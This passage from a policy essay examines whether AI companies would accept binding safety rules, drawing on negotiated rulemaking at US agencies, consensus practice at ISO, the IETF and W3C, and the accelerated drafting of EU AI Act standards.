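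Sacks's test would not distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one. In the two-lab game, a lab that gets 4 when both comply and nothing when it complies alone has good reason to want a binding rule and to refuse to go first. A better test is whether a company will take steps that sacrifice little, because a company that refuses even those probably doesn't want the rule. By that standard, Anthropic's acceptance of outside evaluators is some evidence of sincerity, but not evidence that it would give up its commercial position.

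Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that going first can also change what rivals do. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, complying alone has some benefit, and a company that defects loses some of the people it wants to hire. This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, and it is more plausible for practices that candidates can see and that cost little than for a long delay to a new model.

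On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. A public promise may make each signatory a little more confident in the others, but apart from the damage to its reputation, a company still gains as much by breaking it.

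By November, Amodei was calling for legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, describes a 60-to-90-day pause before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested the government should be able to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said labs should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems.

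A company that secretly skipped such a 90-day pause for each of three model generations would gain about nine months on rivals that observed it. This incentive to cheat resembles the version of the game in which a lone defector scores 5. Even if every company thought lawmakers had listened to it, few would keep to the pause for long without inspections and penalties.

No American law would bind Chinese developers, and a fair hearing in Washington would give them no reason to comply. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists global competition among the obstacles to slowing down, along with the profit motive and Trump's opposition.

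### Finding out what rivals do

Contingent consent requires a way to know whether others are complying. Citizens can see whether their neighbours have gone to war, but a developer can't see whether a competitor has run its safety tests properly. The public tracker of the Seoul commitments gives a rough indication, but its mostly low grades offer little assurance. They could even do harm, since a company with a better grade may decide it is doing more than its share. A low grade is also hard to interpret, because a company might get one for doing too little or only for publishing too little.

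Evaluators inside the companies could find out much more. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks, and by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. But they could reassure Anthropic's rivals only if they could report broken commitments to people outside the company. Anthropic's scaling policy partly meets this need. It requires outsiders to review about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether this made its models safe. Outside reviewers of its risk reports can publish their disagreements as long as they withhold confidential details.

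Better information could also reduce compliance. If inspectors found that a rival was cheating and nobody punished it, p would fall and an honest company would have more reason to stop complying. OpenAI's framework lets the company consider lowering its safeguards after a rival's confirmed release without comparable ones. An authority that publishes violations therefore needs to act on them quickly, or companies that had been complying may stop.

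## Negotiating the rule with those it will bind

Companies may find it easier to trust one another to follow a rule if they wrote it together. In the United States, a federal agency can arrange this through negotiated rulemaking, in which the agency and the affected parties try to agree on a draft rule before the agency proposes it. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, the parties share control over the decision as well as the evidence. If taking part in making a rule leads dissenters to accept it, the effect should be stronger for negotiated rules than for ordinary ones.

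### How a negotiation works

Federal agencies make most of their rules by "notice and comment". An agency publishes a proposal, anyone can comment on it, and the agency considers the comments before issuing a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. In *Negotiating Regulations* (1982), the lawyer Philip Harter argued that the courts and Congress had added so many formal requirements to this process that it had become slow, expensive and adversarial. He thought that parties who bargained face to face could concentrate on what mattered most to them and give way on the rest. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2024), he thought this suited some rules, but "not all or even most".

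Congress endorsed the idea in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, describe its main steps:

1. The head of the agency decides whether negotiating would serve the public interest. A convener can help by finding out whom the rule would affect and whether they would bargain in good faith.
2. The agency publishes the issues it wants to settle and a list of proposed committee members. Anyone whom the rule would significantly affect, and who feels unrepresented, can apply for a seat. The committee normally has at most 25 members, including at least one from the agency.
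3. The committee tries to reach a consensus. Unlike in standards bodies, this means that every member concurs, unless they all agree to a looser definition.
4. If the committee succeeds, it sends the agency a draft rule. Before starting, the agency has to consider whether it will base its proposal on any consensus as far as the law allows, but the Act does not force it to adopt the draft.
5. The agency publishes its proposal for comment in the usual way. Opponents can still sue over the final rule, and courts give it no extra deference.

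People negotiating a rule can agree to it without liking every clause. Kerwin and Langbein (1995), in *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency*, interviewed 101 people who had taken part in eight EPA negotiations. About half said that consensus had meant unanimity, and more than a third described something looser, such as a rule that everyone could live with. Someone who agrees to live with a rule she would not have chosen is close to accepting it while disagreeing with it.

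Supporters of negotiating rules expected that people who helped write a rule would feel it was partly theirs, and so would follow it rather than sue. But a company may also comply because negotiating got it a better rule, just as subsidiaries that could challenge head office's plans may have got better plans.

### Half the rules went to court

In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested whether negotiation saved time and prevented lawsuits, as its supporters had told Congress it would. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiations. They had abandoned 13, were still working on 19, and had issued final rules after the other 35.

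EPA had completed 12 of those rules, more than any other agency. They took an average of 2.8 years from the announcement of the negotiation to the final rule. An earlier study had found an average of 3.0 years for the agency's more substantial rules, but it measured from an earlier point in the process. When Coglianese added three negotiated rules that EPA had not yet finished, the average rose to 3.1 years. So negotiation seems to have saved little or no time.

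Officials and scholars often repeated that 80 per cent of EPA's rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced this figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis behind it. By his own count, opponents challenged 26 per cent of the rules that EPA issued from 1987 to 1991. For significant rules under two major environmental statutes, a fairer comparison for negotiated rules, the figure was 35 per cent. Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules, or half.

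### The gasoline agreement

One of the six rules required cleaner gasoline in smoggy areas. The press had held it up as a model of negotiation. Oil companies, carmakers, producers of renewable fuel and environmental groups had taken part, and a trade publication called their 1991 agreement "nearly litigation-proof". Within ten days of EPA publishing the final rule in 1994, the American Petroleum Institute and Texaco had sued.

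Two oil companies objected to EPA publishing the baseline it had set for each refiner, which they considered confidential. A third disputed its baseline, and a fourth pointed out that two of the rule's formulas were inconsistent. EPA made some concessions to all four. It also settled with a trade association of about 200 tank-truck companies, which had no representative on the committee. The rule made these companies liable if the fuel they carried for refiners did not meet the standard.

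The petroleum institute later complained that the rule's second phase broke the agreement by limiting nitrogen oxides. EPA rejected the complaint, replying that the committee had settled only the first phase. Drivers also blamed the new fuel for headaches and higher prices, and Venezuela and Brazil persuaded the World Trade Organization that the rule discriminated against foreign refiners.

The agreement failed to prevent conflict, but it looks more successful if judged by whether the parties accepted the rule. The oil companies took their objections, mostly over details, to EPA and the courts and usually settled, which is compatible with treating the rule as binding. The truck companies had not agreed to anything, so they had no promise to keep. A similar problem could arise if large AI developers negotiated a liability rule that left part of the cost to the smaller companies that build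 products on their models.

### What twelve rules can show

*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) summarises Harter's objections to Coglianese's counting. Harter said that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. He argued that, with those errors corrected, negotiation cut the time EPA needed by about 32 per cent. He also argued that none of the rules challenged in court was the version its committee had agreed on, so the lawsuits were not evidence that consensus had failed.

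The comparison group was also disputed, because EPA had chosen which rules to negotiate. If it had picked unusually contentious ones, a 50 per cent rate of lawsuits might even be an improvement. Coglianese thought EPA had tended to pick less contentious rules, since it had mostly chosen ones that affected a limited number of parties, sometimes a single industry. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), he replied that none of Harter's criticisms undercut his findings and that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research.

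Coglianese had a good counterexample to Harter's point about consensus. The committee on wood furniture coatings agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern", and three chemical trade associations that were not on the committee sued over the list. But Harter's point still matters for the theory, because if an agency departs from an agreement and a member sues, the lawsuit doesn't show that the member would have fought the rule it agreed to.

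A sample of 12 can still rule some things out. If each rule independently has a probability p of facing a challenge, the chance that opponents challenge at least six of the 12 is

Σ C(12, k) p^k (1 − p)^(12 − k), summed from k = 6 to 12.

If negotiated rules drew lawsuits at a rate of 35 per cent, the rate for significant EPA rules, the chance of six or more lawsuits would be about 21 per cent. Six lawsuits are therefore weak evidence that negotiation causes litigation. But a government review had claimed that negotiation cut the rate to 20 per cent, and at that rate the chance of six or more would be only 2 per cent.

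The result depends on a few disputed cases. Two of the 12 committees failed to reach full consensus, and EPA made a third committee's agreement part of a much larger rule. Without these three cases, four of the nine remaining rules were challenged. If the true rate of challenges were 20 per cent, the chance of at least four would be about 9 per cent. Coglianese's evidence is good enough to reject the claim that negotiation almost eliminates lawsuits, but it can't rule out a modest reduction.

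Lawsuits are also a poor measure of acceptance. Some statutes give opponents only weeks to sue, so organisations file a case to preserve their right to challenge a rule while they talk to the agency. The American Water Works Association did this over a negotiated rule on drinking water, then withdrew its case after several months of discussions. From 1979 to 1990, the main appeals court for such cases decided only 29 per cent of the challenges to EPA rules, and the parties dropped nearly half. A better test would be whether companies followed negotiated rules more faithfully than other rules, but Coglianese did not try to measure this.

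### A promise the court would not enforce

An agency that invites companies to negotiate has to tell them how much their agreement will count. The Education Department faced a dispute over this when it wrote rules for companies that service student loans. According to Chen's case summary, *USA Group Loan Services, Inc. v. Riley*, the rules made servicers liable along with their customers for violations of student-loan law.

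In the Seventh Circuit's *USA Group Loan Services, Inc. v. Riley* (1996), the servicers lost their claim that the department had negotiated in bad faith. They said an official had promised to abide by any consensus unless the department had compelling reasons not to. The department's draft had capped a servicer's liability at the fees it received from its customers, but the proposal the department published for comment had no cap.

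Judge Richard Posner wrote that the promise "sounds like an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". He also held that the promise was unenforceable, as Schuck and Kochevar explain. If a private agreement bound the agency, there would be no point in inviting everyone else to comment.

Posner's reasoning protects people who were not on the committee. The truck companies in the gasoline case, for example, would have had even less influence if EPA had been unable to change the agreed text. But under the ruling, a company may reveal what it can afford and make concessions, then find that the agency has kept the concessions and dropped what it offered in return. That company could be more resentful than if it had only sent in a comment, as in Folger's frustration effect.

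An agency can reduce this risk by promising less. It could promise only to publish the committee's text as its proposal and to explain any later changes, and warn that public comments might persuade it to make some. Companies would then know that the agreement was provisional before deciding how much to concede.

### More satisfied, but with what?

Kerwin and Langbein's interviews are more favourable to negotiation than the court records are. In a second phase, they put the same questions to participants in six comparable rules that the EPA had made in the ordinary way. Freeman and Langbein analyse both sets of answers.

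The clearest difference was in learning. Sixty-two per cent of the negotiators mentioned learning about the technical questions, the issues or other parties' positions, compared with 17 per cent of the other participants. Nearly 20 per cent of the other participants said they had learned nothing new, while no negotiator said so. The negotiators learned mostly from one another. Such learning would be useful in AI policy, where companies know far more about their models than regulators do.

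The negotiators were also more satisfied with the final rule and rated the overall process more highly. The agency appeared about equally responsive to participants in both kinds of rulemaking, so the negotiators did not seem to have gained more power over it. In each group, just under half thought some party had too much influence. Litigation rates were also about the same.

Freeman and Langbein call the greater satisfaction a "legitimacy benefit", meaning that the rule was more acceptable to those who had helped to develop it. This is narrower than sociological legitimacy as Levi and her colleagues use the term, because the interviewers did not establish whether participants felt obliged to obey the rule. A satisfied participant may simply like the rule, and so no longer be a dissenter. The best evidence would come from participants who thought the rule was bad for their organisation and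 followed it anyway, but interviews about satisfaction don't show whether their organisations complied.

Participants who thought a rule benefited their organisation rated the process more highly. In the first phase, each extra point of benefit on an 11-point scale was associated with a process rating 0.3 points higher. Participants in the Swedish experiments also tended to judge a procedure by its result. But negotiators were more satisfied than other participants even when the researchers held the rule's perceived net benefit constant, so benefit does not explain all of the difference.

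People who have spent months on a committee may also convince themselves that it was worthwhile. Freeman and Langbein consider this largely irrelevant, since the satisfaction is real whatever its cause. They add that 95 per cent of the negotiators still named something they disliked. I think the cause matters more for acceptance, because this kind of satisfaction might fade when the first large compliance bill arrives. Many of the interviews took place years after the negotiations, which is somewhat reassuring.

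The interviews covered people who took part in the negotiations. Those who had to carry out the rule may have been less satisfied, like the Volkswagen workers in Puebla. Among participants, small-business representatives rated the process 2.5 points lower than EPA officials did, after the researchers allowed for other differences. Environmental groups reported devoting about half of their available resources to a negotiation, compared with 12 per cent for state governments. Small AI safety groups would probably also have to commit a large share of their resources, and a large developer could wear them down just by asking for more meetings.

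### A method that agencies rarely choose

Negotiated rules made up 0.07 per cent of the final rules that federal agencies published from 1983 to 1996. Schuck and Kochevar show that the method then became rarer. Agencies announced plans for 63 negotiating committees from 1991 to 1999, 22 from 2000 to 2007, and 13 from December 2007 to April 2013. Congress had required 37 per cent of the committees in the first period and 85 per cent in the last, so by then few agencies were negotiating by choice. They may have found the benefits too small to justify negotiating, or they may have disliked sharing control.

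In 2017 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, returned to the subject and treated negotiation as one of several ways to involve the public, alongside requests for information and informal meetings. An agency can use those less demanding methods when it only wants to learn about a problem, and save negotiation for rules where it needs the parties' agreement.

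Congress requires the Education Department to negotiate its student-lending rules, as Brookings' *Federal student lending rules a window into negotiated rulemaking* explains. Under President Obama, the department used this process for a rule forgiving the loans of students whose colleges had defrauded them. The Trump administration reopened the rule, failed to reach a consensus in new negotiations and issued its own proposal, according to The Regulatory Review's *Negotiated Rulemaking and the Borrower Defense Regulation* (2018). Requiring an agency to negotiate therefore doesn't ensure that the parties will agree or that a new administration will keep the rule.

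In November 2025, one of the department's committees reached consensus on how to apply new limits on student loans. Its definition of a "professional" degree, which qualifies students for a higher limit, left out nursing. Nurses' organisations objected strongly, and their members had no reason to feel bound by the committee's agreement.

### Which of Harter's conditions frontier AI meets

An agency could work out the details of an AI statute by negotiating with those it will bind, although the main frontier-AI rules were made in other ways. Frontier AI meets some of the conditions under which Harter thought negotiation would work, as Kerwin and Langbein summarise them.

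Harter thought negotiations could handle only about 15 interests. Frontier developers are few enough to leave room for cloud companies, start-ups, academics and safety groups. The general public is harder to represent, although it has the most to lose in a catastrophe. A safety group can argue for stronger protection, but nobody elected it to accept a compromise on the public's behalf.

Each side also needs enough power to make the others bargain. A developer content with existing law can refuse every proposal and lose nothing if the talks fail. Harter's condition that a decision must be inevitable would help. If a statute required the agency to write its own rule by a fixed date, the developer would have to compare the committee's draft with whatever the agency might impose.

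The issues must be mature, meaning the parties know what they want and have enough information to discuss it. The issues must also allow trade-offs. Incident reporting meets both conditions fairly well. A developer might accept a shorter deadline in return for better protection of its trade secrets, and a safety group might agree if the reports covered models still in testing. Harter thought that better research, not bargaining, should settle questions that research can answer. One such question is whether a test reliably detects a model's ability to help make a pathogen, where a compromise between two wrong answers could be dangerous.

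Harter also considers deeply held values a poor subject for negotiation. A person who thinks it wrong to build superhuman AI cannot trade that view for a better reporting form. Such people could still help design the form, but an agency shouldn't treat their help as consent to the research. A limit on training is a mixed case, because developers and critics might bargain over the length of a pause, but some would reject any pause on principle and others would reject any permission to resume.

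Finally, the parties must trust the agency to carry out what they agree to. The student-loan cases raise doubts about this, and a developer that expects the next administration to discard the rule has little reason to make costly concessions. A narrow agreement on reporting would be easier to keep than a broad one on training, because the agency could adopt it quickly and companies would lose less if the rule later changed.

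A negotiation might also give rivals some of the assurance they lack, because each would see the others publicly agree to the same text. But public meetings are a bad place to describe a model's weaknesses or a company's security. Among the EPA negotiators who explained why they had lacked information, 31 per cent said others had it and did not share it. AI companies would probably be at least as secretive, so the agency would need a confidential way to check what they told the committee.

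## Consensus in technical standard-setting

American negotiating committees normally need every member to agree, which is one reason they stay small. Standards bodies also say they work by consensus, but they let a committee go ahead over an objection as long as it has dealt with the objection properly. They settle thousands of technical questions among competitors, and could hardly do so if each had a veto. Whether an objector then accepts the standard may depend on what counts as dealing with the objection properly.

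### How a lone objector fares

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but the committee must have tried to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments.

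Suppose an engineer on an ISO committee thinks a proposed test for AI systems is worthless, says so at a meeting and does not back down. The committee's leaders then judge whether an important group of stakeholders shares her view. If she is alone, they note the objection and carry on, but if every hospital on the committee agrees with her, they must try in good faith to resolve it, though they need not succeed. The draft later goes to a ballot of national bodies. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, excluding abstentions.

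The engineer has to persuade her country's standards body to appeal, because she can't do it in her own name. The appeal can go up to ISO's Technical Management Board and finally to its Council.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet, has no formal membership and avoids deciding by vote. It works by "rough consensus", which Pete Resnick explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014). A group has rough consensus once it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. Chairs sometimes ask the people in a room to hum for or against a proposal, but only to find out where the disagreement lies.

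In the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an engineer who points out that a protocol will fail on slow networks can hold up a decision backed by a hundred colleagues until someone shows that she is wrong or that the flaw is an acceptable tradeoff. If she then only repeats herself, the chair can declare rough consensus despite her objection. Resnick argues that five people in favour and a hundred against might amount to rough consensus, for instance if the hundred turned up late to repeat a point the group had already answered. Any participant can appeal without a sponsor, first to the chair, then to the IETF's managers, and then to the Internet Architecture Board.

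When an engineer objects to a proposed standard, ISO's leaders look mainly at who backs her, while an IETF chair looks at whether anyone has answered her argument. The IETF's method therefore entitles her to a reply as well as a hearing. Resnick also distinguishes people who would have chosen differently but can live with the result from people who give in because they are tired of arguing. Being able to live with the result comes close to acceptance, but Resnick doesn't count giving in from fatigue as real consensus.

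But the chair decides whether the reply to an objection was good enough, and a dissenter who rejects the reply will probably reject the chair's decision too. The method also works best where someone can show that an objection is mistaken. Engineers can measure whether a protocol fails on slow networks, but measurement can't determine how much more often a hiring system may wrongly reject older applicants than younger ones before it counts as unfair.

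### Why commercial stakes slow agreement

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied how commercial interests affected rough consensus at the IETF from 1993 to 2003, when the internet grew from a mainly academic network into a business. Over that decade, the IETF took longer and longer to finish its standards. Simcoe compared working groups by how much of their discussion came from people at companies, and found that the more commercial groups took longer to agree.

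Simcoe checked whether companies had simply joined the groups with the hardest problems by looking at documents that the IETF publishes for information and that don't commit anyone to a technology. Commercial participation did not slow those documents in the same way, which makes conflict over commercial stakes the likelier cause of slower standards. However, standards may also raise technical difficulties that informational documents don't.

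A little arithmetic shows why stakes would matter. Suppose a company earns 10 if the committee adopts its design and 4 if it adopts a rival's. Holding out for another round costs 1 and gives the company a probability q of getting its way. Holding out pays if

10q + 4(1 − q) − 1 > 4, or q > 1/6.

A university researcher who mostly wants the network to work might value her own design at 10 and the other design at 9. Holding out would be worthwhile only if q were greater than 1, so she should give way at once. The two may disagree just as strongly about the engineering. Someone who gives way may also not have been persuaded, since a company with cheaper lawyers or more patient investors can win by waiting.

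### Copy protection on the web

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, had its most bitter dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions. This standard lets a browser pass a protected film to decryption software that users can't freely inspect or change. Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed it in 2012.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, joined the consortium in 2013 and opposed the proposal. American law restricts breaking copy protection even for many lawful purposes, so EFF feared that companies would sue researchers who found security flaws in the software, or people who adapted films for disabled viewers. It offered to drop its opposition if members promised not to bring such lawsuits. The members did not agree on this, and in July 2017 the consortium's director, Tim Berners-Lee, overruled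 the objections. He had argued that film companies would protect their films with or without the consortium, and that users would be safer watching them in a browser.

EFF then found enough support among members to force a vote, in the first appeal of its kind in the consortium's history. Members voted 108 for the standard and 57 against, with 20 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 65 per cent were in favour and 35 per cent against, which would have failed both of ISO's tests if the members had been countries. The consortium published the standard in September, and EFF resigned the same day.

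EFF doesn't make a browser, so it had nothing to comply with and lost little besides its seat by leaving. It continued to oppose the American law itself through a lawsuit it had started in 2016. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had more to lose. It also disliked the standard, but announced in 2014, three years before the vote, that it would support it, because people who couldn't watch films in Firefox would switch to another browser. Mozilla would probably have done the same regardless of how fair the process was, or whether there was one at all.

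### Office Open XML

The second dispute concerned the file format behind Microsoft's .docx documents. Governments were starting to prefer software that used open, international standards, and ISO had approved a rival format, OpenDocument, in 2006. Ecma International, an industry standards body, then submitted Microsoft's format to ISO and its sister organisation, the IEC, through a "fast-track" procedure. National bodies voted on a finished text of about 6,000 pages that no ISO committee had drafted.

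The first ballot failed in September 2007. Only 53 per cent of the active countries were in favour, and 26 per cent of all votes were against, one point over the limit. National bodies sent in about 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates, and Ecma proposed roughly 1,000 responses. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to go through the responses. They discussed a minority of them and settled most of the rest in a single block of votes. Countries could then change their ballots, and the format passed with 75 per cent of active countries in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against.

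This was a comfortable result under ISO's counting rules but a poor one by Resnick's standard, since nobody can seriously address hundreds of technical objections without discussing them. The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, partly over how the Geneva meeting had been run. The heads of ISO and the IEC advised against taking the appeals further, and in August the two organisations' management boards dropped them, so an appellant who distrusted ISO had to rely on ISO to judge the complaint.

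Norway's standards body voted yes although most of its expert committee was opposed, and 13 of the committee's 23 members resigned. Government technology agencies from Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela and three other countries declared that they could no longer take the quality of ISO's standards for granted. Yet people kept exchanging .docx files, and by that autumn OpenOffice, the free rival to Microsoft's software, could open them. Its users needed to read the files other people sent them, whatever they thought of the Geneva meeting.

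Microsoft was slow to follow the standard. ISO had approved a strict version of the format and a transitional one for older features, but Office could not save files in the strict version until 2013. The changes that critics had won to the written standard therefore had little effect for years. In 2010 Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting, criticised Microsoft for this delay.

### When following a standard counts as obeying the law

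Users were the reason Mozilla and OpenOffice followed standards they disliked. The AI standards now being prepared in Europe add a legal reason. The EU's AI Act sets fairly general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. (General-purpose models have a separate code of practice.) CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, are writing the details.

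European bodies write "harmonised" standards at the European Commission's request to support a law. The Commission cites these standards in the EU's Official Journal only after checking them against that law. As the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, companies that rely on a cited standard are automatically deemed to comply with the corresponding law (a "presumption of conformity").

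A company can still ignore the standard and show in its own way that it meets the Act. If following the standard cost a small firm €200,000 and building its own case cost €500,000, ignoring the standard would cost the firm an extra €300,000 and leave it less certain of satisfying the regulator. In the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) concludes that such standards are often mandatory in practice.

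The presumption also affects people who will never buy the standard. A job applicant who thinks hiring software rejected her unfairly may find that the law presumes the company met the legal requirements. A committee writing an ordinary standard, such as one for the shape of a plug, mainly needs the consent of manufacturers, and those who dislike the plug can make another. When the standard helps decide whether the applicant has a case, the committee needs broader consent, or at least a process that she could reasonably regard as fair. In Waldron's terms, the experts' claim to write the rule rests on their knowledge, but she is among those with a claim to a say in it.

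The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, but by then the committee has made its choices and objectors have to try to reverse them.

### Who sits on the committee

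CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 of its participants. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16 per cent from academia and 9 per cent from civil society. The European Commission replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the full register had more than 200 experts. It acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and considered this natural for highly technical documents.

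A year later, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman about a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had begun in March 2025. It found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be right, because the observatory grouped consultants with companies, while a self-employed consultant might describe herself as independent even if her main client sells AI systems. Outsiders can't check this, and even the committee's internal list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

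Members of a standards committee can have little influence if they lack the time to take part. Gornet interviewed members of the committee and found that experts from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers could afford it. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money. The patient company that Simcoe describes would have an advantage in these conditions. By April 2025 the workload was so heavy that the committee had a policy paper with tips on managing stress, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

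EU grants make up some of the difference. The trade union confederation receives about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, and ANEC, which represents consumers, about €1.37 million. Small Business Standards, a grant-funded body for smaller firms, chairs the working group on risk management and quality management. So the weaker interests have some influence, though an activist who can attend only one meeting a month will still have trouble keeping up opposition to a team that attends them all.

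Gornet also found that standards bodies avoided hard choices about values by keeping their texts general. Vagueness makes consensus easier to reach because few people keep opposing a sentence that commits them to nothing. It is a form of the shallowness that Downs and colleagues saw in treaties. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of its main concerns was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

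### The shortcut of October 2025

By then, the standards had missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025, and the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In September 2025 the committee's secretariat briefed EU governments on the delay. In its slides, included in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the secretariat attributed the delay to the complexity of the subject and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard before. It also described consensus as crucial to high-quality standards, though slow to reach.

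Three weeks later, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two measures. First, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Second, if national members approved a draft at the public enquiry, the stage at which anyone can comment, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote.

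The boards justified the measures mainly by saying that companies needed the standards by the end of 2026 to comply with the Act. They called the measures exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. The Commission supported them and attributed the delays mainly to a shortage of technical expertise, which a small group of the best-informed people might overcome.

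MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reports that the leaders of several AI standards asked CEN and CENELEC to bring back the consensus process. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports that critics thought a smaller drafting circle and fewer steps weakened the "core principle of consensus", and that drafters warned the new process was likely to do serious harm. The accelerated drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where people disagree about values as well as engineering.

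If CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote after a draft passes the enquiry, the committee deals with national members' comments in the next version of the standard. This delay matters more than the loss of the formal vote, since members already vote at the enquiry. A national body could point out a real flaw in a test for bias, and the flawed test could still give companies a presumption of conformity until the committee revised it. An IETF chair could not declare rough consensus in that situation, because the group would not yet have answered the objection.

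The timing probably made the change harder to accept, because experts had spent years on these drafts under one procedure and the boards changed it near the end. In the Swedish experiments, students reacted badly when organisers interfered with a vote. Unlike those organisers, the boards did not favour one side of the argument about content, and they had a deadline they had not set. Some project leaders may also have resented losing control of their texts, which is a weaker complaint than unfairness to the public.

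### What happened to the drafts

ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee's chair responded by working with the heads of the working groups and projects on a plan to carry out the decision while taking the experts' concerns into account. The Swedish municipalities that let parents influence how a school closed did something similar. In both cases, the decision stood, but its opponents could influence how it was carried out.

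The shortcut did not deliver the standards on time. In December 2025, ETUC said the first part of the trustworthiness draft, *prEN 18229-1*, was expected to go to public enquiry on 23 January 2026. The catalogue of iTeh, a company that sells standards, instead lists the date as 28 May, fifteen months after the original due date. The table shows how far the main drafts had come.

| Standard | Earlier target for public enquiry | What happened |
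|---|---|---|
| Quality management | None given | Enquiry closed January 2026; adopted July; legal effect from October |
| Trustworthiness, part 1 | February 2025, then January 2026 | Sent to enquiry 28 May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | August 2025 | Sent to enquiry 7 May 2026 |
| Risk management | Soon after December 2025 | Sent to enquiry May 2026 |

Objections delayed the risk-management group, which had to work through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft. The cybersecurity group was delayed because it had to rewrite its text after the Commission judged that it was not yet good enough to give companies a presumption of conformity. The Commission can refuse to give a standard legal effect even when the committee's experts firmly support it.

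The quality-management standard, which covers how a company organises its checks and records, was adopted first. Its working group had agreed unanimously on the text on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site, still listed the risk-management and trustworthiness standards as under development after the quality-management standard was published. Quality management was probably an easier subject than bias, so its earlier adoption is weak evidence that real consensus is faster.

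The deadline has since moved. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, and EU governments adopted an amending law in June 2026. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The boards met in October 2025, before the proposal, and could not have counted on a delay. But an expert who gave way then because time had run out might now feel there had been time to argue.

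Most of the committee seems to have kept working. About 200 people registered for its plenary in Copenhagen a month after the decision, including trade unions, consumer groups and children's-rights campaigners. It is hard to tell whether particular objectors left, because the membership lists and minutes are confidential. Even if they stayed, that would not prove they accepted the decision. An expert whose employer sells hiring software will be affected by the standard even if she leaves, and she would lose her say in it, whereas EFF lost very little when it left the web consortium.

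### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

The Commission replied that a draft standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the court's ruling on public access did not apply to drafts or minutes. It said disclosing them would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. It added that holding the committee to the conflict-of-interest rules for Commission expert groups would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

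The last point justifies letting interested companies take part, but not hiding who they are. The argument about drafts is legally tidy but doesn't address why people want to see them, which is that the final text alone doesn't show whether the committee answered an objection or ignored it. In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission that transparency remained an important unresolved issue, and that the court had not decided whether the public interest extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

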